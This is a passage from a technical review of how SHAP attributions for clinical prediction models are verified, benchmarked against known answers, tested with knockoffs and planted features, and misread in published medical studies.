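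Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on ten rows from each of several public datasets, with 100 background rows and a limit of 600 seconds per run. The standard exact method ran out of memory above 20 features. VeriSHAP found exact values for a network with 25 features in a median of 316 seconds. With 30 features, it came within 1% of the network's output in 322 seconds, and with 60 features, within 10% in 13 seconds. It could not find tight limits for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, including the hepatitis C and lung cancer data.

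A margin of 10% can be too wide for ranking features. If the output is 1.8, it allows an error of 0.18 in either direction, which is too large to tell whether lactate, at 0.416, ranks above blood pressure, at 0.336. A margin of 1% allows an error of only 0.018, which is small enough to rank them.

VeriSHAP's running time depends on the network's structure as well as the number of features. For a dataset describing mushrooms, it took 25 seconds to compute the exact values for the main network, which had a single hidden layer of eight units. It took 670 seconds when smooth tanh units replaced the $\max(0,z)$ units, and 199 seconds for a larger network with connections that skip layers. The survival networks of Erion and colleagues were far larger, so these results give little reason to expect tight limits for them.

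VeriSHAP is still useful for checking the estimators used in practice. On the three largest datasets for which Boetius and colleagues had exact values, KernelSHAP ran out of memory before it matched VeriSHAP's accuracy. A newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. A single run of an estimator is much faster than VeriSHAP but gives no measure of its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure its variation took longer than running VeriSHAP on two of the three datasets.

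Proven limits can't make an unfaithful value faithful. For the first test in the two-test network, they would only confirm the misleading zero.

A faithfulness score may not detect an estimation error, and can even favour the faulty estimate. For the 60-year-old with raised lactate and normal blood pressure, the exact SHAP values are 0.096 for lactate and −0.144 for blood pressure, but DeepExplainer gives 0 and −0.048. Replacing lactate with its mean doesn't change this patient's output, and replacing blood pressure with its mean raises it by 0.24. The Faithfulness Estimate is therefore 0.89 for the exact values and a perfect 1 for DeepExplainer's.

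### Randomising the weights

In a weight-randomisation test, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, which erases what the network learned from patient data, and then computes the attributions again. If they look the same as before, the original attributions can't have described what the network learned.

Suppose someone charts how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean. For the 80-year-old, lactate scores 2.0, blood pressure 1.5 and age 1.3. This chart fails the test because it would be identical for any network, but a clinician might still find it convincing because it highlights the unusual findings in a sick patient.

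Some similarity between attributions before and after the weights are randomised is normal, even when the attributions are exact, because SHAP values in a linear model also depend on how far the patient is from the mean. Suppose a patient is three standard deviations above the mean on one test and half a standard deviation away on another. If the weights are random and normally distributed, the first test gets the larger absolute SHAP value about 89% of the time. Analysts should therefore compare many patients, or rankings averaged over patients, before concluding that a method ignores the model.

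Passing the test is only weak evidence that attributions are faithful. DeepExplainer's values change when the weights change, including the values that are wrong for the 60-year-old. A program that converted the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

The test can be stricter for a network trained with a group lasso. The example network excludes sodium, so randomising only the later layers still leaves sodium with no path to the output, and its marginal SHAP value must stay at zero. Randomising the first layer gives sodium new weights, so its value should normally become nonzero. If an explanation fails either part of the test, the software has a fault or the explanation reflects something other than the network.

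### Do benchmark scores predict what helps people?

All these checks compare attributions with a model. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, examined whether common benchmark scores predict how people respond to the explanations. They compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in absent features, using five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and payment fraud. The models were logistic regressions and tree-based models, not neural networks.

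The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. For each case they saw the model's risk score and the patient's or customer's data. Most cases also included a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short sentences describing them, while the rest had no explanation, for comparison. The version of SHAP varied at random. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

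No version of the explanation detectably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions, but several made participants more confident. With conditional SHAP, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater than without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may lead people to trust a model more without making better decisions.

The accuracy result is imprecise. For the version with the best estimate, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't exclude a moderate benefit or a small harm.

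Benchmark scores did not predict which explanations people would find clear. Replacing absent features with zeros gave the best average score on a deletion test, which removes features in order of attribution and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but the odds that participants called these explanations clear were 0.57 times the average. Treating every absent feature as independent of the others gave one of the lowest scores on the matching insertion test but the clearest explanations, with odds 1.52 times the average. In an analysis of individual cases, none of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

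More concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence. Developers often justify sparse penalties by saying that people understand short explanations better. This result neither supports nor refutes that argument, because the concentration came from the version of SHAP, not from a model trained to use fewer features.

Estimation error may also have affected the comparison, because some participants judged a rough approximation of the SHAP version under test. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the SHAP values. For most versions, the networks' top feature matched that of a careful KernelSHAP run in at least 80% of cases, but the figure was 63% for conditional SHAP and 53% for a version based on counterfactual examples.

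Clarity and confidence are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so the mismatch doesn't show that the benchmark scores measure faithfulness poorly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using the scores to debug a model's explanations, and testing separately whether the explanations help decision-makers.

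## Checks against a known answer

Researchers testing attributions on a trained network usually don't know the right attributions in advance, but they can build a case where they do by writing the model themselves or simulating the patients. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that the known answer can be either which features influence the model's output or which features produced the outcome in the data.

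### One model, two different right answers

Suppose that in a simulated population, recovery depends on haemoglobin and not on haematocrit, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.98. The simulation computes each patient's recovery score as 0.6 times haemoglobin plus noise. A lasso model fitted to a few hundred of these patients happens to give haematocrit a weight of 0.5 and to exclude haemoglobin. For a patient one standard deviation above the mean on both tests, three explanations look like this:

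| Explanation | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | Right test on top for the model? | Right test on top for the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.245 | 0.255 | yes | no |
| Weights copied from the simulation | 0.6 | 0 | no | yes |

Marginal SHAP describes this model perfectly but fails when scored against the data. The only explanation that passes comes from someone who never ran the model. The model and the data disagree because the lasso selected the wrong clinical test during training.

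Akhavan Rahnama (2023) describes this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. If an explanation disagrees with the simulation, either the explanation or the model may be wrong. He prefers to test explanations on models simple enough to read, such as a linear regression, where the weights give the known answer, but he sees limits to this too. A linear model is too easy a test for explanations of networks, as is the synthetic benchmark of Erion and colleagues.

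Another way to avoid the problem is to build the network by hand. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) does this for an image classifier, because a trained one may pick up quirks of its data, such as the background of a picture. The paper concedes that trained networks are more like the ones people use. The example network with lactate and blood pressure was also built by hand, which is why it could expose DeepExplainer's errors.

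### Knowing the function doesn't settle the numbers

Even when a function is fully known, researchers still have to define how much of its output to attribute to each feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They generated the labels from a formula, but defined a feature's true importance as how far the trained network's output fell when they lowered that feature by one step. These importances therefore describe the network, even where it learned the formula imperfectly.

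Each method's score is the overlap between its shares and the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Slopes scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. But the true shares came from changing inputs by one hundredth, which is nearly the same as measuring a slope, so the test strongly favoured slopes. KernelSHAP compared each row with a row of zeros, which is a much larger change.

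For the 80-year-old with both signs in the example network, reducing age by one year lowers the output by 0.05, and changing either lactate or blood pressure from 1 to 0 lowers it by 0.8. By this definition, age gets 3% of the credit and the two signs get 48.5% each. The exact SHAP values give age 57%, lactate 24% and blood pressure 19%. Their overlap score would be 0.46, even though each value is correct by SHAP's own definition.

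*AGOP-IxG* (2026) takes the answer from the formula instead. Its linear benchmark has 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which 15 are pure noise. Each feature's true share depends on its weight in the formula and the row's distance from the mean. The trained network chose the right class in 92.1% of test rows. The benchmark counts any credit given to a noise feature as an error, even if the network did learn to respond to that feature.

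### The Bank Underground simulations

The same ambiguity affects a larger experiment from June 2026, described in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground. They simulated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly (median absolute correlation of about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

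They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before) and a neural network to each dataset. They explained every model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes as one feature varies. Then they compared the ranking of the top ten features with that of the true coefficients, and repeated everything 500 times.

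With independent features, the rank correlation between the two orders was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. However, a single misplaced feature can cause a low rank correlation. Moving the top feature to tenth place while keeping the other nine in order lowers it to 0.45.

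The known answer here is the set of coefficients in the formula that generated the data. Correlation could have lowered the agreement because the fitted models may have divided their dependence among correlated features differently from the formula, or because the explanations may have described the fitted models badly. The experiment can't distinguish between these two causes.

For the linear regression, comparing the SHAP ranking with the fitted coefficients could separate errors in the attribution from errors in the fit. If all features have the same spread, marginal SHAP ranks them by the absolute size of their fitted coefficients, even if they are correlated. Any remaining disagreement with the true coefficients would then come from the fit.

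Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods become unreliable with realistic data. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads a SHAP chart as a list of what drives the outcome. They also say that the misplaced features give users a false sense of how the model works. This doesn't follow, because the model may depend on a feature that played no part in generating the outcome. Their advice to group correlated features and report one score per group helps with both problems.

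### Real patients with simulated outcomes

Simulated features rarely have the skewed distributions and complex correlations of hospital data, so some researchers keep real patients' records and simulate only what happens to them. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026) does this with 36 features from MIMIC-IV, a public database that includes intensive care records. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses up to 24 hourly readings from each of 3,000 patients in a sepsis cohort from the same database. Both papers examine treatment decisions rather than attributions.

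*Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) simulates people's responses to a treatment from real features, then measures what share of the attribution falls on the features that determine the response. A low share can result from a flaw in either the model or the explanation.

A hospital can remove this doubt by writing a risk function by hand instead of training a model. It can then run the function on its own patients' records and compute SHAP values for it. The correlations in the data are real, and the hospital knows exactly what the function depends on.

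### Random columns, shuffled copies and knockoffs

Another approach, which needs no simulated outcomes, is to add a negative control, a column that carries no extra information about the outcome. Any score this column gets shows how high a useless feature can score by chance. A column of random numbers is the easiest kind to make, but also the easiest for a model to reject, as in LassoNet's noise test.

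Shuffled copies of the real columns at least have realistic values. *Robust learning framework for a scalable remote monitoring of autonomic dysreflexia*, a study of a complication of spinal cord injury, uses a program called BorutaSHAP to make them. The program keeps a feature only if its SHAP scores are consistently higher than the copies' scores.

But shuffling a feature also breaks its correlations with the other features. In the simulated population above, haematocrit has a correlation of 0.59 with recovery because it closely tracks haemoglobin, while its shuffled copy has a correlation of about zero. Haematocrit would therefore tend to beat its copy easily, even though it adds nothing to a prediction of recovery once haemoglobin is known.

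Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, preserve the correlations between features. Software generates an artificial column for each feature, without using the outcomes, so that swapping any feature with its knockoff would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The knockoff of haematocrit therefore has the same correlation with haemoglobin as haematocrit does, 0.98, and can substitute for haemoglobin equally well. If haematocrit adds no information beyond the other features, it should score higher than its knockoff only half the time.

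This makes it possible to estimate how many selected features are irrelevant. Let $W_j$ be the score of feature $j$ minus the score of its knockoff. An irrelevant feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative $W_j$, so the number of features below $-t$ indicates how many irrelevant ones lie above $t$. The filter uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q,$$

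and selects the features with $W_j\ge t$. Here $q$ is the target for the false discovery rate, the average share of irrelevant features among those selected. If 40 features lie above $t$ and three lie below $-t$, the ratio is 4/40, or 10%.

The 1 in the numerator causes a problem for small clinical tables. At a target of 10%, the filter has to select at least ten features or none, so it would often return nothing for a table where eight of 30 columns matter. *Knockoff-ML* (Wang, Li and Yang, 2025) made five knockoffs of every feature, which lowers the minimum to two.

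Near-duplicate features are a further problem because they can make the knockoff filter miss features that matter. A common way of constructing knockoffs gives every feature the same correlation with its own knockoff, and this correlation has to be high if any two columns nearly coincide. With haemoglobin and haematocrit in the table, it is at least 0.96 for every feature, even serum albumin, which is unrelated to either test. A feature can hardly outscore a knockoff that similar to it.

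Wang and colleagues applied knockoffs to mean absolute SHAP values, using five types of tree-based model and the records of 50,591 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. For death within seven days, at least three of the five types selected the same 18 of 88 features. A lasso selected 58 or 79, depending on the penalty strength. In simulations that kept the correlations among the 88 features, the lasso and other conventional methods selected too many irrelevant features in most scenarios. But the simulations left out many of the hardest cases. If the lowest blood pressure affected the simulated outcome, Wang and colleagues made the highest and mean blood pressure affect it too, so these related features could never count as false discoveries.

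The filter limits how many irrelevant features are selected, but it can miss relevant ones. When Wang and colleagues retrained one of the models on only its selected features, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.921 to 0.899. They call the loss negligible, but it suggests that some of the omitted features carried useful information.

### GRIP2: knockoffs with a group penalty

Zou and Tian combine knockoffs with a penalised neural network. GRIP2 feeds the network all the features and all their knockoffs, and penalises the first-layer weights of each column $j$ by

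$$\lambda\sum_{j}\|w_j\|^{a},\qquad 0.1\le a\le 1.$$

At $a=1$ the penalty is the group lasso. Two near-duplicate columns with weights of length 0.5 each have the same total penalty as a single column with weights of length 1. At $a=0.5$ the pair's penalty is 1.41 and the single column's is 1, so a smaller $a$ pushes the network towards using only one of the near-duplicates.

Any one setting could favour the wrong column, so GRIP2 varies the settings during a single training run. It draws a random penalty strength and a random $a$, trains for 25 or 50 steps, records the length of every column's weights, and draws again. A column's score is its average length over all blocks of training. Zou and Tian expect relevant features to stay active under many settings and irrelevant ones only occasionally. The filter then uses each feature's score minus its knockoff's score.

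In the main simulation used to test GRIP2, 100 of 500 features affected the outcome, and each of these had irrelevant neighbours with correlations of up to 0.8. The noise had five times the variance of the signal. At the highest correlation, GRIP2 found the largest share of the relevant features and selected the most similar sets across repetitions. Averaging the other methods over several random seeds improved them only slightly and inconsistently.

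A second experiment used real smartphone sensor data with a simulated outcome. GRIP2 kept the false discovery rate within its target, while two competing methods often exceeded theirs. Before making the knockoffs, Zou and Tian removed near-duplicate features and kept only one feature from each closely correlated group. A hospital that did the same would have to choose which red-cell tests to leave out.

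The test on real outcomes concerned mutations that make HIV resistant to seven drugs. Zou and Tian compared the selected mutations with a list that virologists had compiled, and repeated the analysis 50 times with a target of 5%:

| Method | Share of listed mutations found | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| Lasso | 19.1% | 3.7% |
| SHAP | 7.0% | 2.9% |

GRIP2's lead over the lasso is small. The standard errors are almost three percentage points for each method, and the lasso did better for two of the seven drugs. The network also had only one hidden unit, so each mutation had a single first-layer weight and there was no group of weights to penalise. The result is therefore weak evidence for GRIP2 in larger networks. The SHAP scores came from a network without a sparse penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether SHAP or the missing penalty caused the low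 figure.

When the knockoffs are exact, GRIP2's guarantee applies to false discoveries about the outcome. A feature counts as relevant if it carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. A stand-in for a missing cause, such as insulin prescription in the kidney disease simulation, therefore counts as relevant.

The guarantee requires only that training and scoring treat each feature and its knockoff alike, so it doesn't make any score faithful. It would still hold if later layers had rescaled the weights, or if SHAP values replaced the weight lengths and misstated what the network depends on. Poor scores would only make the filter miss more features. The hospital also runs a different network, trained without knockoffs, which may exclude a feature that the filter selects.

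### A planted-feature test for a clinical network

A hospital can combine these ideas to check a network trained with a group lasso, starting with the explanation software. Suppose 30% of its patients have low blood pressure (D = 1). The hospital adds a yes/no column $z$ and sets it to 1 for a random 20% of patients. It then copies the network and adds one hidden unit to the copy. This unit computes $\max(0,z+D-1)$ and has an output weight of 0.8. The rest of the network stays the same.

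The marginal SHAP values of $z$ should now match those of lactate in the example network. For a patient with $z=1$, the value should be about 0.416 if blood pressure is low and 0.096 if it is normal. DeepExplainer would give 0 in the second case, so the hospital would discover the error without knowing anything else about what its network had learned.

To test the penalty, the hospital has to plant columns in the data and retrain. It adds three to the real patient table:

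- a noise column, made by shuffling the creatinine values
- a near-duplicate of haemoglobin, made by adding a small random error, with a correlation of 0.98
- a marker that a random 30% of patients have and that adds 1.0 to the log-odds of death.

The marker can't affect deaths that have already happened, so the hospital simulates new outcomes. It fits a simple risk formula to the real records, using haemoglobin but not its near-duplicate. It then adds 1.0 to the log-odds of every patient with the marker and draws each patient's outcome from the resulting probability. Next, it trains networks at, say, eight penalty strengths with five random seeds each. For each of the 40 networks, it examines the first-layer weights, computes marginal SHAP values, and replaces the planted values one at a time to see how the output changes.

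| Planted column | Finding | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | All weights are zero, but SHAP is clearly not | The software or its settings are at fault |
| Noise | Replacing it changes the output, and it outranks several real tests | The network has fitted noise, and SHAP reveals this |
| Near-duplicate | It outranks haemoglobin, and replacing it changes the output more | SHAP describes the network correctly, though the outcome depends on haemoglobin |
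| Near-duplicate | SHAP is near zero, but replacing it changes the output | SHAP hides a dependence |
| Marker | Switching it changes the log-odds by 0.6, and SHAP agrees | The penalty has shrunk the effect, and SHAP is faithful |
| Marker | Switching it changes the log-odds by 1.0, but SHAP implies 0.6 | SHAP misstates the effect |

If the marker has the same effect in every patient, "SHAP agrees" means that the SHAP values of patients with and without the marker differ by that effect. For a shrunken effect of 0.6, patients with the marker should have a SHAP value of 0.42 and the others −0.18.

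A single noise column is a weak benchmark, because a useless real feature would outrank it about half the time by luck. With 19 noise columns, it would outrank all of them only about 5% of the time. The near-duplicate of haemoglobin is more informative when compared across networks trained with different random seeds. If it ranks above haemoglobin in some networks and below it in others, the hospital should report the two as a pair.

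The marker also shows how large an effect a given penalty can hide. If the networks exclude the marker at the three highest penalty strengths, those penalties can remove a feature that multiplies the odds of death by 2.7 in 30% of patients. A real feature's absence from the chart at those strengths would then be weak evidence that it doesn't matter in patients, although its SHAP value of zero would correctly show that the network doesn't use it.

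The 40 networks have extra columns and simulated outcomes, so they test the training method rather than the exact network in use. The test is also fairly easy, because the marker is unrelated to everything else in the table. In a harder version, the hospital would give the marker mostly to patients with low blood pressure and make it raise the risk only for them.

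## What clinical studies report and what readers may conclude

None of the clinical studies in this section planted a feature or replaced single values to test its attributions. Several instead treat agreement between lasso and SHAP as evidence that the selected features are the right ones.

### When lasso and SHAP agree

In *Risk prediction for symptomatic ischemic cerebrovascular disease based on ultrasound indicators*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 626 patients at one hospital with fatty plaques in the carotid arteries of the neck, which can cause strokes. Of these patients, 375 had a stroke. An automated search chose the features and the model, LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.93 in 125 test patients. A separate lasso regression picked seven features, including all six in the model's final list, and SHAP ranked narrowing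 of the artery highest. Chen and colleagues call the lasso result "independent validation" and say that lasso and SHAP together confirmed the six predictors.

The lasso was a partial check on the LightGBM model's predictors, because a different model could have selected different ones. But it was fitted to the same patients, so a chance pattern in their data could have distorted both models. The lasso also captures only straight-line effects. Logistic regression, which has the same limitation, reached only 0.63 on the test patients, so much of the LightGBM model's accuracy probably comes from curves and interactions that a lasso can't confirm. SHAP only divided the LightGBM model's output among the features it already had, which doesn't test the predictors.

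The SHAP values for the paper's example patient also don't sum to the reported probability of 0.92. The base value of 0.32 and the listed contributions of +0.38, +0.35, +0.22, +0.19 and −0.11 total 1.35. Diabetes, the sixth feature, has no listed value and would have to contribute −0.43, although the patient has diabetes and the paper treats it as a risk factor. If the values are log-odds, 1.35 corresponds to a probability of 79%, and diabetes would have to add 1.09 to reach 92%. Diabetes would then be the largest contributor, but the paper ranks ulcerated plaque first.

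*An interpretable AutoML-based prediction model for enteral nutrition intolerance* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted which of 645 patients with severe tuberculosis would not tolerate tube feeding. Its SHAP values pass the same check. The eight values for the high-risk example add up to 0.566 and the prediction is 0.966, which implies a base value of 0.400, consistent with the 39.8% of patients who were intolerant. The model also reached an area under the curve of 0.88 in 219 patients from a second hospital, a test that the carotid study lacks. But this paper too describes lasso and SHAP as "dual-dimensional validation", and it reports that the lasso selected all eight of the model's features, although its list of the selected features leaves one out.

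In *LASSO regression-based machine learning model for differentiating spinal tuberculosis, pyogenic spondylitis*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to the lasso model itself, which left even less room for disagreement. They studied 481 patients from one hospital, each with spinal tuberculosis, another bacterial infection of the spine or a degenerative condition. They ran the lasso on 1,000 resamples, kept the 12 of 50 features that it selected most often, and fitted a final lasso model to these. In 143 validation patients, the areas under the curve for the three diseases were 0.84, 0.68 and 0.90. They write that SHAP further verified the "clinical rationality" of the model's logic.

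The SHAP analysis could not have contradicted the feature selection, because every feature with a nonzero coefficient in a linear model gets a nonzero SHAP score, and the 38 features left out of the model can't appear in the chart.

All 1,000 resamples come from the same 481 patients, so they are not separate tests either. If all 50 features were independent of each other and unrelated to tuberculosis, the one most correlated with the diagnosis would still typically have a correlation of about 0.11, and this correlation would keep its sign in about 99% of bootstrap resamples. Resampling shows how much the selection varies (the lasso kept anywhere from 13 to 50 features), but it can't show whether a pattern exists only in these patients. The validation patients also appear to have been among those used to choose the 12 features, which would make the reported accuracy too high. Liang and colleagues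 acknowledge that the model still needs validation in other hospitals. Repeating the selection there would be the equivalent check for the features.

### What a cutoff of 0.025 justifies

Xiang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk*, used SHAP to remove features. They filmed 114 newborns crawling towards the mother's breast and trained a network to grade how well each one did. The network had 140 features, 75 behavioural and 65 clinical. They kept all the behavioural features, dropped every clinical one with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.025 or less, and refitted the network on the remaining 95.

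The cutoff makes the network smaller, which is reasonable with 94 newborns for training. It doesn't prove that the 45 dropped features were unimportant to the first network, since a network can depend on a feature whose average score is low. If each dropped feature had a score just below the cutoff, the scores would add up to about 1.1, which on a probability scale is more than the whole range from 0 to 1.

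The cutoff is also biased against rare conditions. If a yes/no feature is present in a share $p$ of patients and always changes the output by $\Delta$, its mean absolute SHAP value is $2p(1-p)\Delta$. Meconium-stained amniotic fluid occurred in one of the 114 births. Even if it moved a predicted probability from 0 to 1, its score for that output would be only 0.017. A network can't learn much from one case, so dropping such a feature may be sensible, but its low score is weak evidence that its effect is small.

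The refitted network had an average area under the curve of 0.77 in 20 test newborns. Xiang and colleagues don't report the first network's accuracy, so readers can't tell what the dropped features contributed. They computed the SHAP values on all 114 newborns, including the test cases, and say that this makes the results too optimistic. The bias may be smaller than if they had chosen features by their correlation with the outcome, because calculating SHAP values doesn't use the outcomes. This reasoning holds only if the first network never trained on the test cases. They present the work as a proof of concept and say that SHAP does not establish causes.

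### The models behind GRASP

Luo, Li and Cao (2026), in *GRASP*, combine SHAP with a group penalty to select features for predicting death. They developed the method on US national health survey data and tested the selected features on 15,082 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The procedure involves several models:

1. A tree-based model (XGBoost) learns to predict death, and the software averages its absolute SHAP values within each group of features to get a score $s_g$.
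2. A logistic regression with a group lasso penalty is fitted to the same outcome. The penalty on each group is multiplied by a weight proportional to $e^{-s_g}$, so groups with high scores are easier to keep.
3. New logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models are trained on the features that remain.

The SHAP scores used for selection describe only the XGBoost model in step 1. A group's exclusion in step 2 reflects the penalised regression. A hospital using one of the models from step 3 would need new attributions for that model. A high score in the new attributions would not independently confirm the selection, because step 2 already favoured features with high SHAP scores from step 1.

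With the default settings, SHAP may have had little influence on the selection. The penalty for a group with a score of 0.1 is only about 10% smaller than for a group with a score of zero ($e^{-0.1}=0.905$). The group penalty may therefore explain much of the result.

GRASP selected 23 features on average, compared with 44 for the lasso, and its selections were more stable. Models trained on its features predicted about as well. Luo and colleagues also claim that GRASP's features are the most interpretable. Their evidence is the level of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH, an enzyme that damaged cells release) at which the feature's SHAP curve changes. This was 168.8 units per litre with GRASP's features and 144.7 with the lasso's. They compare these levels with a published clinical cutoff of 315, which comes from intensive care patients with heart failure, not the general population. Even the closer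 level is little more than half the cutoff, and a match would have made the explanation more plausible but would not have made it more faithful to the model.

### From the model to the disease

Readers often mistake the model's features for a list of what matters in the disease. Chen and colleagues found that carotid artery wall thickness did not help their model. Their biological explanation is that wall thickness matters less once plaques have formed. That may be true, but the model's inputs also included plaque thickness and the degree of narrowing, either of which may have substituted for wall thickness.

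A high rank is just as ambiguous. Chen and colleagues don't clearly state whether the ultrasound scans came before the strokes. If some came afterwards, an ulcerated plaque may be what remained after the plaque ruptured and caused the stroke. The model could still classify patients correctly, but the ranking would not show that ulceration predicts a future stroke.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject a model because an attribution contradicts what they know. In the kidney disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues, higher age lowered the predicted risk, which was correct for hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues therefore consider explanations a poor way to judge whether a model makes medical sense.

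### From an attribution to the effect of a treatment

In the tube-feeding study, SHAP values were higher for patients who received a short-peptide formula, which contains partly digested protein, than for those who received intact protein. For the high-risk example patient, the formula added 0.153 to the predicted probability. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that switching to intact protein would lower the patient's risk by 15 percentage points. Doctors prefer short-peptide formulas for patients whose digestion is already poor, so the patients who receive them are probably at higher risk to begin with.

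A made-up example shows how strong this effect, called confounding by indication, can be. Suppose the short-peptide formula lowers every patient's risk by 10 points:

| Patients | Formula | Number | Risk of intolerance | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor digestion | short-peptide | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Poor digestion | intact protein | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Normal digestion | short-peptide | 20 | 10% | 2 |
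| Normal digestion | intact protein | 80 | 20% | 16 |

Of the 100 patients on the short-peptide formula, 50 are intolerant, compared with 30 of the 100 on intact protein. A model that has the formula but no column for digestion predicts a risk 20 points higher for the short-peptide formula, although that formula actually lowers the risk. Its SHAP values are +10 points for the short-peptide formula and −10 for intact protein. These values describe the model correctly, but a doctor who acted on them would raise patients' risk.

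*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) distinguishes the prognostic question of what drives a predicted risk from the causal question of what distorts an estimated treatment effect. It also describes a use of SHAP that better suits the causal question, which is to explain a model that predicts who gets the treatment. For tube feeding, this might show that doctors choose the formula based on signs of poor digestion, if the data include those signs.

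Even researchers who state the limitation can overlook it when they draw conclusions. Xiang and colleagues found that the network predicted poorer crawling when the mother had received pethidine, an opioid painkiller, shortly before the birth. They argue for more careful, individual timing of painkillers. Earlier studies they cite also link these drugs to poorer newborn behaviour, but the SHAP values add no evidence about what changing the timing would do.

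### From a patient's score to what would change their risk

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 15% when the average is 10%. Blood pressure adds 4 percentage points, age adds 2 and current medication subtracts 1. The 4 points are blood pressure's contribution to the model's prediction, so readers can't take them as the amount by which treating the blood pressure would lower the patient's risk.

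A SHAP value compares a patient with the average patient, not with a treatment target. Suppose the model adds 0.2 points of risk for each unit of systolic blood pressure, and the average pressure is 140. A patient with a pressure of 160 gets a SHAP value of 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, but lowering the pressure to a target of 120 would reduce the predicted risk by 8 points. A patient with a pressure of 140 gets a SHAP value of zero, although reaching the same target would reduce that patient's predicted risk by 4 points.

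Entering the new value into the model gives the right change in the prediction only if the other features stay the same. The spinal model includes both albumin and the ratio of albumin to globulin, which are blood proteins. If a patient's albumin rises and globulin doesn't, the ratio rises too, so entering only the new albumin value would describe a different patient. Even a correct change in the prediction doesn't show what treatment would do, for the reasons that apply to the feeding formula.

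Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want the provider of a model to prevent such misreadings. Their cards add to an explanation information about its stability and a plain statement of what the user can and can't conclude from it. For SHAP, the card also shows whether the values are connected to the prediction at all, a connection that is possible only if the model has no strong interactions. The example network would be a difficult case because it uses the product of lactate and low blood pressure.

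### Missing values and tests that nobody ordered

A model can depend on whether a doctor ordered a test, even if the dataset has no column for this. Suppose 60% of patients have no lactate measurement because their doctors saw no reason for concern, and 4% of these patients die. Of the 40% with a measurement, 14% die. The developers replace the missing values with the mean of the measured values, 2.4. A flexible model can then predict 4% for a lactate of exactly 2.4 and 14% for any other value.

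The average prediction is 8%, so lactate has a SHAP value of −4 points in patients without a measurement and +6 points in the others. A chart would show lactate as an important feature, even though the model's predictions don't depend on how high the lactate is. If the hospital started measuring lactate in everyone, almost nobody would have a value of exactly 2.4. The model would then predict a 14% risk for nearly all patients, although their true average risk would still be 8%.

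A model's dependence on whether a test was done is easier to see when a separate column records this. In the survival network, for example, the highest-ranked columns mostly recorded missing results. Developers can also plot SHAP values separately for measured and filled-in results, then switch the "measured" column while keeping the test value fixed.

The clinical studies handled missing values differently:

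- Chen and colleagues excluded patients with missing baseline data, and Liang and colleagues analysed only patients with complete profiles. Their models can't have learned from blanks, but patients who get every test may differ from those who don't. Both the average prediction and the SHAP values then describe a fully tested group.
- Luo and colleagues removed variables with more than 10% missing and filled the remaining gaps with the median or the most common value. They took these values from the training patients, as a hospital would have to do.
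- Li and colleagues had less than 1% missing for every variable, so the filled-in values probably mattered little. They calculated them separately for the training patients and each test group. A doctor with a single patient has no test group to average, so a model in use would need fixed values.

Some values are missing because they don't apply to the patient. In the newborn study, 68 of the 114 mothers received no pethidine, so they had no interval between the last dose and the birth. Xiang and colleagues don't state in the main text what number the network received instead. If it was zero, the network could distinguish mothers who never received pethidine from those who received it just before the birth only by using another column, such as the number of doses. The SHAP values for the interval would then be hard to interpret even as a description of the network.

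### Do clinical models need explanations?

Some researchers value explanations mainly as a way of finding faults. A developer who sees a high score for the hospital number, or a strange dip at exactly the filled-in lactate value, knows which input to check. Carriero and colleagues also accept auditing and generating hypotheses as reasons to explain a model. The evidence that explanations find faults reliably is weaker. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* accepts using explanations to debug models during development, but cites work in which they failed to reveal spurious correlations.

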